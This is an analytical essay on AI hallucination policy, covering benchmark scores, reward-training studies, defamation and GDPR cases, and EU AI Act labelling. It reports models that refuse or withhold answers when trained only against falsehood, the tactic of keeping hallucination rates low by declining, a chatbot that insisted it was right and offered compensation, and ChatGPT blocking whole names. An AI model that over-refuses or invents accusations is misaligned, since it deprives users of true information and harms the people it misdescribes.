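Scoring that penalises errors has become more common. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test with difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. At the launch in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. By December 2026, the top score in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 67, even though the company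 had removed the easiest questions in October. The share of wrong answers is the share of right answers minus the score, and the remaining questions are those the model declined or answered only in part.

| Model | Time | Right | Score | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Later in 2026 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% |
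| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% |

The table isn't a controlled comparison, because it covers different models from two companies and the questions changed before the last row. Still, the share of wrong answers fell by two thirds, while the share of questions declined barely changed. Models can give fewer false answers because they have more knowledge, without declining more often. A regulator who sees fewer false answers therefore needs the shares of questions answered correctly and declined to tell why.

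Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which lawmakers might see as the obvious figure to use in a law. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined. Claude Fable 5.2, the overall leader, does poorly on this measure. The table implies that it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rates in December, at 4 percent, followed by a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8 percent. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, the lowest rate was 1 percent, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Such a small model has little room for facts, but it can get that rate by declining almost every question it would otherwise get wrong.

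The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 50 it didn't get right, or 20 percent. If the developer teaches it the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, it still gets 10 wrong, but the rate is now 10 out of 20, or 50 percent, so a legal limit of 30 percent would ban the better version.

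Reported rates can also change for reasons that outsiders can't easily check. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, archived copies of the announcement listed its hallucination rate as 4.2 percent at 3:11 p.m. and 2 percent at 5:20 p.m., according to Fortune (2026). The figure for the previous model also fell, from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance. Under a legal limit of 3 percent, the new model would have failed with the first figure and passed with the second.

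### When training against falsehoods makes models say less

Like lawsuits, a training score can make a company's systems withhold answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how users react to refusals, cites an extreme case from an earlier test called HalluLens. On one set of factual questions, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate when it answered, but it wrongly refused 56.77 percent of the questions that had an answer. This shows that a low hallucination rate can accompany frequent refusals, but not that one caused the other.

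To test the cause directly, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two small open models to write long answers and changed only the reward. In one version, an answer earned 1 point if AI judges found no unsupported sentence in it, and 0 otherwise. Each additional sentence is then another chance to lose the point. If every sentence has a 95 percent chance of being supported, a five-sentence answer earns the point 77 percent of the time and a ten-sentence answer 60 percent.

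A second version rewarded answers for covering the points on a checklist written for each question. A third version based 50 percent of the reward on support, 40 percent on coverage and 10 percent on being better than the untrained model's answer.

| Model | Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage (0 to 1) | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
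| | Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| | Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| | Mixed | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None (before training) | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| | Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| | Coverage only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |
| | Mixed | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

Rewarding support alone roughly doubled the share of clean answers, but the second model covered less than half as much of what the question called for. In early runs, its answers shortened so quickly that the researchers penalised very short ones. Performance also fell on tasks where facts hardly matter, such as creative writing, where Qwen's win rate against a fixed competitor dropped from 20.8 to 10.8 percent. The mixed reward avoided most of these losses and still raised the share of clean answers, though by less than the strict reward did.

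Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, and AI systems wrote the checklists and judged the answers. Even so, this is the best evidence that penalizing falsehood alone makes models withhold information, because only the reward changed. It also suggests that counting what an answer leaves out is a workable fix.

How a developer counts omissions also matters. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalised answers that made few claims, and late in training the model became wordier and less accurate. Checklists are more specific, but they can miss serious errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes pairs of medical answers that got practically the same checklist score although one contained a clinically critical error. Adding known types of error to the checklist helped, but only for errors that someone had thought of in advance. Checking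 the answers against retrieved documents caught some of the others. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if the work meets every item on the checklist. Used as a training reward, this rule might bring back the caution that Wang and colleagues measured.

Teaching a model to decline only the right questions is harder than teaching it to decline. In the 2025 training study, half the practice questions included an instruction to write "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test questions, the model failed every unanswerable one. This matters for the threshold method because, as Kalai and colleagues concede, ordinary users rarely state how sure they want a system to be. A developer can add a standing instruction to every conversation, but then the developer chooses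 the threshold for everyone.

Some errors also resemble knowledge in a model's internal processing. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes inventions about subjects a model has learned little about from errors based on real associations, such as giving a politician's birthplace as the city where she made her career. After training on examples of the first type, a Llama model refused 82 percent of new cases of that type, but training on the second type carried over poorly to new cases. A rule that pushes developers to make models refuse more often may therefore remove the obvious inventions first and leave the plausible mistakes, which users are less likely to catch.

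### The accuracy paradox

Li and colleagues object more broadly to making accuracy the main target. They use the term "accuracy paradox" for when efforts to reduce hallucinations by raising accuracy worsen existing harms or create new ones. They don't want developers to stop improving accuracy, but they think a regulator who concentrates on it will neglect, and may damage, the trustworthiness of information, users' autonomy and the diversity of views in society.

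Their central claim is that as systems become more accurate, users trust them more and check less, so the remaining errors do more harm. They cite research in which people with more confidence in AI tools put less critical thought into their work. That supports the link between confidence and checking, but not the conclusion that people end up worse off. If the error rate falls from 5 percent to 0.2 percent and users stop checking, they accept 2 false answers in every 1,000. To accept fewer when the rate was 5 percent, they would have had to catch more than 96 percent of the errors, which few people manage. The claim is more plausible if users also start to rely on the system for riskier decisions, such as whether to sign a contract without a lawyer.

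Li and colleagues argue more convincingly that an answer can be free of errors and still be manipulative. They mention users who reported that ChatGPT had recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, in a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination. The anecdote proves little, but the vaccine posts on Facebook showed on a large scale that material can mislead without any flagged falsehood. An accuracy score doesn't detect this. The argument that such scores make the problem worse uses the word "accuracy" loosely. Li and colleagues write that accuracy targets lead developers to optimise fluency and a confident tone, but a test that compares answers with known facts gives no points for tone. The pressure to please comes from scores based on people's reactions, like those in El and Zou's experiment.

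The evidence for harm to autonomy and society has a similar gap. The paper cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information, was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4 percent of cases. It also cites a brain-scanning study of 54 people, which found lower brain connectivity in those who wrote with an AI assistant, and a study of 293 writers, whose AI-assisted stories were more alike than the unassisted ones. These studies compare AI with people, or people who have an assistant with people who don't. None compares a system built for accuracy with one built for something else, so they can't show that the accuracy target caused the harm. The claim that accuracy rules would push developers towards mainstream opinions is also a prediction. Li and colleagues support it by pointing to models' measurable political leanings, but those could have come from the training text or from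 the people who rated the answers.

An experiment could separate these causes by giving people two versions of the same assistant, trained for different scores, and recording how often they check its answers and how varied their own work becomes. There is already better evidence for a narrower version of the paradox. Counting only right answers rewards guessing, and Wang and colleagues' models left things out when they were punished only for falsehoods. Li and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, that systems express their uncertainty, which a rule on the share of correct answers would discourage.

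## Liability for false statements about people and companies

A test score averages a system's errors over thousands of questions, while a lawsuit concerns specific statements about a person or company. The plaintiff has often never used the system. If a chatbot gives a cook the wrong oven temperature, the cook can switch to another chatbot, but switching doesn't help a roofer whom the chatbot calls a fraudster, because the roofer's customers are the ones asking. Liability lets the roofer seek compensation or a court order that makes the provider stop repeating the claim.

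The provider could then make its system more accurate or have it stop answering questions about roofers. Its choice depends partly on what courts expect, which has so far differed among Germany, the United States and China.

### The Munich judgment

In January 2026 someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Above the usual links, Google showed an AI Overview, a summary its AI writes from web pages. The summary began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices, including subscription traps, frequent name changes and unanswered letters. It also advised readers what to do if a bill arrived. Six days later, another version added claims of unexpected bills for company listings and "premium packages", sent after supposed phone calls that many customers couldn't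 remember.

The AI had mixed up several companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, and none of the linked pages connected that business to the publisher. The publisher and one of its subsidiaries sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text.

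On 28 May, LG München I (2026), one of Munich's regional courts, held Google directly liable for claims in an AI Overview. German law distinguishes between those who cause a violation and those who merely contribute to it. Courts had treated ordinary search engines as contributors, liable only after someone has told them about an obvious violation, as Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. The Munich court decided that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, because the overview answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that Google had introduced the AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms.

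The judges also explained why earlier rulings in Google's favour didn't apply. In the 2013 autocomplete case, Google had to act only after a complaint, but autocomplete suggests a question, whereas the overview gave an answer. Search engines are protected because the internet would be unusable without them, but people can find their way around it without AI summaries. Google can also compare a summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. If Google were not responsible, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the claims.

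Google's lawyers argued that users can check the links and know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. Google's own statements about the overviews are in tension. In January, the company told an Illinois court that the disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews conveyed facts, according to the legal news service Mealey's (*Google*, 2026). After the Munich ruling, a spokesperson quoted in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) emphasised that the vast majority of the overviews were accurate.

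The rules of proof can affect whether people are warned about real scams. Google had to show that claims damaging to the publisher's reputation were true. It submitted negative customer reviews, including some about subscriptions that people had paid for but not received. The court held that reviews by unknown people were not enough. A provider may have no better evidence when its summary warns about a seller who really is dishonest. Review sites are usually liable only after a complaint, so displaying an accusation is safer than summarising it.

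The publishers lost on two points. They failed to disprove the claim that they worked with a debt collector, and the court considered this claim too harmless to shift the burden of proof to Google. They also wanted to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way, but the court found that neither summary contained it and that readers might at most infer it. German law prohibits an implied message only if it is a factual claim that readers can hardly avoid inferring. A summary that arouses suspicion by selecting true facts is therefore much harder to challenge than one that states a falsehood.

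The order prohibits Google from repeating eight claims about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary, and it applies beyond Germany. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or detention for Google's managers. The publishers didn't have to prove that Google was at fault, because German law doesn't require fault for this kind of order. It does require fault for damages, which the publishers didn't receive.

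By the time of the judgment, Google was showing a new overview that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that this settled the matter. The court disagreed because Google had not signed a binding promise with a penalty attached and couldn't rule out that the old text would return.

The ruling is preliminary, and *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. Disputes over preliminary injunctions can't reach the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. A definitive answer is more likely to come from a case in Hamm, where the judges based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

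Lower courts disagree in the meantime. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, a Frankfurt court accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable for false AI overviews, but it rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons because the text was not false when read in full. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin ruling made four days after the Munich one. The Berlin judges rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims, reasoning that users understand AI summaries as digests of other people's websites. The firm finds the Berlin view more realistic and warns that the Munich approach could encourage overly restrictive moderation.

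### Warnings and fault in the United States and China

A year before the Munich judgment, OpenAI won a case in the US state of Georgia. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. AEI, an American think tank, recounts that ChatGPT warned him it couldn't open the link he had provided, but eventually produced a summary. It contained a false accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the group. Riehl, who was on the group's board, worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented.

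Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out three grounds for the decision, each sufficient on its own. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up, would not have taken the text as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He also conceded that he had suffered no damages, so he had none to recover.

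Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew ChatGPT would make mistakes. The judge, whose order Eric Goldman's blog quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, rejected this because it would make a developer liable for every error "no matter the care it took". OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to reduce hallucinations led the industry, and Walters offered no contrary evidence. Google's lawyers similarly argued in Munich that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges noted that Google had provided nothing to support this.

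Goldman, a law professor, thought the lawsuit was too weak to learn much from, but he pointed out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, there is little left to sue over. He also saw a problem with judging care by industry practice, because OpenAI largely sets that practice and smaller companies may be unable to afford it. Tedone expects warnings to give less legal protection as people come to trust AI more, since a reasonable reader will then be more likely to take its statements as fact.

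A stronger case is pending in Minnesota. Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer, sued Google in March 2025, alleging that AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. One customer withdrew from a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the reports were false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

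In January 2026 a federal judge sent Wolf River's libel suit against Google back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains why the case is stronger than earlier ones. Wolf River appears to have evidence of real losses and doesn't seem to be a public figure. American public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private company would normally need to show only negligence.

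Even public figures may have better prospects than Walters did if the provider ignored their complaints. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements that its AI allegedly made between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of rape. His lawyers had written to Google before the first of these statements. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case, partly because Google's inaction after such letters could be evidence of actual malice (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She also declined to weigh the disclaimers until there was evidence of who had seen them. The ruling settles little about the facts, because at this stage she had to accept any allegation that could possibly be true, including the AI's "admission" that it had given falsehoods about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users.

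The Illinois case in which Google relied on its disclaimers has also survived in part. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he filed an amended complaint in October accusing Google of continuing to show falsehoods about him long after he complained.

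The Hangzhou Internet Court in China took a view closer to the Georgia court's in a decision reported in early 2026. A chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university's campus. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The user sued the provider for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that a chatbot can't make a binding promise on its provider's behalf, and that the provider was liable only if it was at fault. It found no fault because the provider had displayed warnings and used accepted techniques to improve accuracy. The user had also failed to prove any loss.

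| Case | Fault required | Weight given to warnings | Conduct rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich publishers | None for an order to stop | Very little | Checking summaries against their sources; preventing repetition |
| Walters | At least negligence; actual malice for some damages | Heavy | Repeated warnings; documented work on hallucinations |
| Wolf River | Probably negligence | Undecided | Undecided |
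| Hangzhou | Negligence | Heavy, as part of reasonable care | Warnings and standard accuracy techniques |

Some of the differences come from the facts. Riehl had read the warnings and did not believe the output, so the warnings had worked. The Hangzhou user had also seen warnings and could have checked the university's website. Wolf River's customers may have seen warnings too, but the company could not control whether they heeded them. A court could reasonably give warnings more weight when a user sues than when the victim is someone else.

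### The European right to accurate personal data

The Munich publishers couldn't use European data-protection law, because it protects only people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People can also demand a correction. Unlike a defamation claimant, they don't have to show that anybody believed the falsehood or that it hurt their reputation. The most serious violations can cost a company 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

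The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed complaints against OpenAI under these rules. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. When he asked OpenAI to correct it, the company replied that it couldn't, and that it couldn't block the date from appearing in answers without also blocking other information about him.

In March 2025 noyb filed another complaint, in Norway, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it produced a false account in which he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The account included his correct home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer produced this account. The group argued that the false data might still be inside the model, and that a small disclaimer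 doesn't excuse inaccurate personal data.

Enforcement has been slow. The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to its Irish counterpart, which received it in September 2024 and was still working on it in March 2025, almost a year after noyb filed it. In Holmen's case, noyb directed its complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that OpenAI's Irish office was not solely responsible for the decisions at issue.

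OpenAI's reply about the date of birth shows why developers may prefer blocking to correcting. A hospital can correct a date of birth by changing one entry in a database, but a language model has no such entry. What it has learned is spread over billions of numbers, and it composes a new answer each time. In Holmen's case, the model had probably not learned the false claim that he was a murderer, but made up a plausible story around an unfamiliar name. A developer can train the model on the right answer, but it may still get the fact wrong when someone words the question differently. A filter that stops any answer containing the name is easy to build and test, but it also blocks true statements about that person and statements about anyone else with the same name.

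### Why liability may suppress true statements

People worried long before AI that liability for false statements would also deter true ones, which is one reason American law requires public figures who sue for defamation to prove actual malice. The economic argument is that a provider pays for its false statements but doesn't collect the full value of its true ones. If a chatbot correctly tells a homeowner that a builder is reliable, the homeowner and the builder get most of the benefit, and the provider gets a little subscription or advertising money.

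Suppose a true answer is worth *V* to everyone concerned, a false one does harm *H*, and the system's chance of being right is *p*. Answering does more good than harm if *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or in other words if

*p* > *H*/(*V* + *H*).

A provider that collects a share *s* of the value and pays a share *q* of the harm will answer if

*p* > *qH*/(*sV* + *qH*).

The numbers in the table are invented. A true answer is worth $1, a false one does $9 of harm, and the provider collects 10 percent of the value.

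| Who decides | Answers if the chance of being right is above | Gain from turning a false answer into a true one |
|---|---|---|
| Provider that pays none of the harm | 0% | $0.10 |
| Provider that pays 10% of the harm | 90% | $1.00 |
| Provider that pays all of the harm | 98.9% | $9.10 |
| Someone who counts all benefits and harms | 90% | $10.00 |

With full liability, the provider withholds answers that are between 90 and 98.9 percent likely to be right, even though giving them would do more good than harm. With no liability, it answers everything. If it pays damages equal to a tenth of the harm, it answers the right questions, because it then bears the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. But it gets only a tenth of the benefit of improving its system, so it will invest too little in accuracy. In this example, no level of damages leads the provider both to answer the right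 questions and to invest enough in accuracy.

The loss from full liability shrinks as systems improve, because more answers pass the stricter threshold. In practice, providers pay for far less than the full harm. Many victims never learn what a chatbot has written about them. Tedone notes that answers vary from user to user, which makes it hard to establish how many people saw a falsehood.

The incentive to withhold is strongest once a court has issued an order. Suppose a summary about the Munich publisher earns Google two cents, again an invented figure. If repeating a forbidden claim brings a €250,000 fine, showing the summary is profitable only if the chance of repetition is below about 1 in 12.5 million. The real incentive is weaker, because €250,000 is the maximum and German courts impose such fines only on a company that is at fault. Still, Google's safest course is to show no summary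 for that name.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

Late in 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; Jonathan Turley, an American law professor; and Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data-protection authority. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake. ChatGPT could soon write that name again, but several others remained blocked.

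At least two of the cases fit the economic argument. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had been convicted of taking part in a bribery scandal that he had helped expose. ChatGPT also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. Blocking their names removed these falsehoods along with everything else ChatGPT could say about the two men, so a voter who asked about Hood could no longer learn from it that he had been a whistleblower.

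The block affected other people too. A teacher with a pupil named David Mayer couldn't have ChatGPT sort the class list. A website owner could also have put a blocked name on a page to interfere with ChatGPT's summaries of it.

This is limited evidence that a provider will sometimes withhold true statements to avoid repeating false ones. OpenAI didn't publish its reasons for blocking each name, so privacy requests may explain some of the blocks. Users found only a handful of blocked names, and ChatGPT continued to discuss millions of other people. The cases also date from a time when ChatGPT had only just begun to search the web. A model that reads current pages before answering is more likely to describe a person accurately, as the change in ChatGPT's answers about Holmen suggests.

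Later cases don't show a general retreat into silence. After the Munich publishers complained, Google's overview eventually began to distinguish them from the dubious company, which was more useful to readers than saying nothing. UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, describes how Google's AI named an illustrator as the murderer in a case they had only illustrated. Google quickly corrected the error. If Starbuck's and Keene's allegations are true, Google neither corrected nor blocked the falsehoods about them, which suggests that the threat of liability was too weak to have much effect.

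Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that AI search services will respond to the Munich ruling by no longer naming businesses that are easy to confuse with others. Such a change would hurt small firms with common names most. The prediction is plausible but unconfirmed. Researchers could test it by tracking how often searches for company names produce an AI summary in Germany and in countries without such a ruling. They would also need to check whether the remaining summaries had become more accurate.

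### Duties to correct and to take care

Without liability, the harm from a false statement falls mostly on the person or company it describes. If Wolf River's allegations are true, a company that never agreed to be the subject of an AI summary lost customers because of an error it couldn't have prevented. Google lost little, because people looking for a solar installer have little reason to change search engines when a summary is wrong about one installer. In the example with invented numbers, a provider that doesn't have to pay for the harm gains 10 cents from correcting an error that costs everyone $10 in total. Relying on the market therefore works worse for falsehoods about third parties than for those that annoy the provider's own customers.

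A duty to correct errors after a complaint would reduce the incentive to withhold information, because a provider would pay nothing for an honest mistake it didn't know about. The Munich judges considered such a limit but didn't need to decide on it, since the publishers had complained twice. They rejected the idea that Google should have to act only on obvious violations, because Google can check its summary against the sources. Under the Delaware ruling, too, a provider will find it harder to plead ignorance after a detailed complaint.

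Under this approach, the victim has to discover the falsehood and bear any harm it does before it is corrected. The approach can also suppress true criticism. When a provider receives a complaint about what its AI said about a small company, it can pay someone to investigate or delete the text, and deleting is usually cheaper. PPC Land has reported that German businesses systematically use complaint procedures under the EU's Digital Services Act to have critical online reviews removed. Companies could do the same with AI summaries that warn about them. Google Maps now shows how many reviews it has removed from a German business's page, and a similar notice on AI summaries would at least let readers know that something was missing.

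The law could also make blocking less attractive. A legislature could require the narrowest correction that works, so a provider that blocked a name entirely would have to show why it couldn't correct the particular claim. It could require complainants to identify the false statement and give evidence, and penalize knowingly false complaints. Providers would still need a deadline, because an AI summary can reach many readers while the provider investigates.

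Under fault-based liability, as in Georgia and Hangzhou, a provider that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the remaining errors, so it has no legal reason to withhold answers that might be wrong. Providers have a reason to improve their systems up to the required standard, but not beyond it. If warnings count as reasonable care, a provider can meet the standard without preventing any falsehoods. If courts require more than warnings but are vague about what, cautious companies may withhold answers to be safe.

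Walters lost on this point because he had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Evans and colleagues suggest testing for negligence by comparing a system with others of its time, which could supply such evidence. A court could also ask whether the system had checked its statement against the sources it cited. That check would have caught the Munich error, because the cited warning was about somebody else.

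## Labels and warnings on AI output

The courts in Georgia and Hangzhou gave companies credit for warning users that a chatbot could be wrong. A warning does not restrict what the system writes and relies on readers to allow for errors, so it is cheap to add and gives officials little power over what counts as true. Researchers can test whether warnings leave people better informed by measuring how they react. This matters more now that the European Union requires several kinds of label under Article 50 of its AI Act.

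### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, from deployers, who use them professionally. The table summarises their duties concerning generated content, based on the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 50*.

| Duty | Falls on | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are dealing with an AI system | Providers | When it is obvious |
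| Put machine-readable marks in generated audio, images, video and text | Providers | Routine editing that barely changes the content |
| Disclose deepfakes, realistic AI-made images, audio or video that people would wrongly take for authentic | Deployers | Lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| Disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | Text that a person has reviewed, if someone takes editorial responsibility |

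The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments in force since July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. That date has passed, so all four duties now apply. Breaking them can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

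The EU's AI Act leaves a lot of AI output unlabelled. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains that someone acting in a private capacity who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it, but an advertising agency does. Nobody has to label content from before August 2026. A newspaper can leave an AI-written article unlabelled if an editor has examined its substance, though a spell-check isn't enough. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, a law firm's summary, adds that a chatbot's reply doesn't count as public-interest text if only the person who asked can see it. The provider must tell that person that a machine is answering, but Article 50 doesn't require a warning that the answer may be false.

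A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed it by 18 November, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the part for providers. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate.

Under the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), providers should mark most output in two ways. The first is signed metadata, information attached to a file in a form that reveals tampering. The second is a watermark, a pattern that software can detect but people don't notice. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and texts shorter than about 150 words need neither. Providers must also offer a detector, usually for free. They must make these detectors work together by February 2027, so that a journalist checking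 a suspicious picture doesn't have to try every company's tool.

Deployers have to put the letters "AI" where people will see them without clicking. In a deepfake video, the label must appear at the start and again after interruptions such as advertisements. The EU offers free icons that include the word "generated" or "modified", because people in several member countries found them clearer and easier to notice than icons without either word. The code doesn't report whether the icons changed which claims people believed.

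### Origin and truth

These labels show where something came from and, according to the code, aren't meant to show how trustworthy it is. If a hospital uses an AI-generated likeness of its chief doctor in a video that correctly explains how to store insulin, the video needs a label. A rumour that insulin is poisonous doesn't need one if a person wrote it.

Yet the Commission also expects people who know they are talking to a machine to "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". That works only if AI-made content is less reliable than the alternative and readers know by how much. If a label leads someone to trust an accurate AI answer less and turn to a neighbour who is usually wrong, they end up worse informed.

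Visible labels will also appear mostly on the work of people who obey the law, since a fraudster who clones a director's voice to request a bank transfer won't begin the call with a disclaimer. Machine-readable marks depend less on users' compliance because the provider's software adds them automatically. But people can remove some marks or use a model whose developer never added any, and according to the code itself, tools for recognising AI content without marks are not yet good enough. Readers may then take the missing label as a sign that a fake is real.

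### When a missing warning looks like approval

Research on fact-checking shows how that can happen. Facebook began attaching warnings to disputed news stories in 2016, but fact-checkers could examine only a small part of what people posted. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested what readers conclude when a headline has no warning. In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of true and false headlines. Warnings on some of the false headlines modestly lowered belief in them, but people who saw these warnings rated the remaining headlines as more accurate than did people who saw no warnings.

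In the second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing. The figures show how often they chose false ones.

| What people saw | Labelled false headlines | Unlabelled false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | None shown | 29.8% |
| "False" on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "False" on some false headlines and "true" on some true ones | 13.7% | 26.9% |

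In the second group, a missing label could mean either that a fact-checker had approved the headline or that no fact-checker had seen it. The labels on true headlines removed this ambiguity, and the unwanted effect disappeared.

The following calculation shows when partial labelling backfires. Suppose people believe 30 percent of false headlines when none are labelled, and that labelling some of them changes belief as it changed sharing. In rounded numbers, people then believe 16 percent of the labelled false headlines and 36 percent of the unlabelled ones. The totals for 100 false headlines are as follows.

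| False headlines with a label | Labelled ones believed | Unlabelled ones believed | Total believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no labelling scheme) | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 32.4 | 34 |
| 30 | 4.8 | 25.2 | 30 |
| 50 | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| 90 | 14.4 | 3.6 | 18 |

Total belief in falsehoods rises if fewer than 30 percent of the false headlines carry a label. In general, if a label lowers belief by *d* points where it appears and raises it by *u* points where it doesn't, the scheme backfires when the labelled share is below

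*u*/(*d* + *u*).

Here, the break-even share is 6/(14 + 6), or 30 percent. This assumes that the increase stays at 6 points however rare the labels are. If readers hardly ever saw a warning, the increase would probably be smaller, and the break-even share could be lower.

Some extra trust in unlabelled headlines is justified. If half of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers label 10 of those 50, then 40 of the remaining 90 are false, so the chance that an unlabelled headline is false drops from 50 to 44 percent. But a reader who assumes that fact-checkers catch four out of five falsehoods would put that chance at 17 percent. The harm comes from readers overestimating how many falsehoods get labelled. The table leaves out the true unlabelled headlines that people become more willing to believe, which a full assessment would also count.

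Clayton and colleagues did not find this effect when they tested two labels on about 3,000 Americans in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020). The share who considered a false headline accurate fell from 29 percent without a label to 19 percent with "Disputed" and 16 percent with "Rated false", but neither label significantly changed belief in the unlabelled headlines. The two results may be compatible, since Clayton and colleagues divided fewer people among more conditions and could have missed a small effect. A general warning that social media contains misleading stories did cause harm, because it lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

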